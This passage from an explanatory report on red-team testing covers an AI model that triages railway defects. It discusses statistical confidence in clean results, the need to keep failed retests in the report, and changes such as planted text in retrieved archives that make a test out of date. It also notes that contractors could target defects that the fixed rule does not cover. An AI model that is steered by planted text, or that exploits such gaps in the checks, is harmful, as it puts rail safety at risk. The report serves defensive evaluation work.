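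The total can hide a weaker result for some defects. Suppose the inspection equipment could not measure 30 of the 300 defects, such as loose fastenings, so the fixed rule did not apply to them. Finding no violations in those 30 cases rules out only violation rates above about 9.5%. The railway still depends on the assistant's judgement for these defects, and a contractor who understood the system would target them. The operator could test more of them, or put them all in the same-day band if there are few enough.

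The testers should also run the attacks with the fixed rule switched off. Suppose the assistant then mishandles 18 of the 300 defects. The verdict for the complete system is still that the testers observed no penetration, but the violation rate without the rule is 6%. The operator now knows that the rule is essential and that a future manager should not remove it as a duplicate of the assistant's work.

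The repaired system must also stay within the matching limit of 10%. If it sends 80 of 1,000 non-critical defects for same-day repair in ordinary use, the rate is 8%, with an interval from 6.5% to 9.8%, which meets the limit. The testers should also repeat the baseline, because the original assistant mishandled some critical defects even when reports were honest.

The report should include every retest, even the failed ones, because a system that hasn't improved can still pass by chance. If the true failure rate stays at 1% and the operator tests ten changed versions on 300 new defects each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test will show no failures.

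### Changes that require a new test

A clean result applies to the system that the testers examined. Six kinds of change can make it out of date:

| Change | How it could affect the rail result |
|---|---|
| Model | A new version follows instructions that the old one ignored |
| Prompt | An edit meant to shorten summaries makes the assistant leave out crack lengths |
| Retrieved sources | The operator adds an archive that contains reports with planted text |
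| Tools | A new scheduling tool can change the repair list without going through the checking software |
| Permissions | Contractors gain the ability to correct measurements, which the fixed rule relies on |
| Objective | The railway starts to treat shorter cracks as critical, and the old test included none of them |

The last change can turn a pass into a failure even though nobody has changed the software. The operator may not know about a change of model, because vendors can update a hosted model, so it should ask the vendor for a fixed version or advance notice. Allahbakhsh and colleagues add that an AI's memory accumulates and users change their habits, so an operator should also retest at regular intervals.

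Few organisations could run 300 cases after every edit to a prompt. A smaller test of 60 new defects and the 21 that originally failed would catch a serious mistake quickly. If none of the 60 led to a violation, the operator could rule out a rate above about 5%, but would still need the full 300-case test before claiming that the changed system met the 1% ceiling.

The AI Act sets a much higher threshold for changes. High-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply can generally stay without meeting the new requirements, as long as their design does not change significantly. A one-line edit to a prompt could undo a repair, but it would probably not legally count as a significant change. A thorough repair might count as one, and the provider would then have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.
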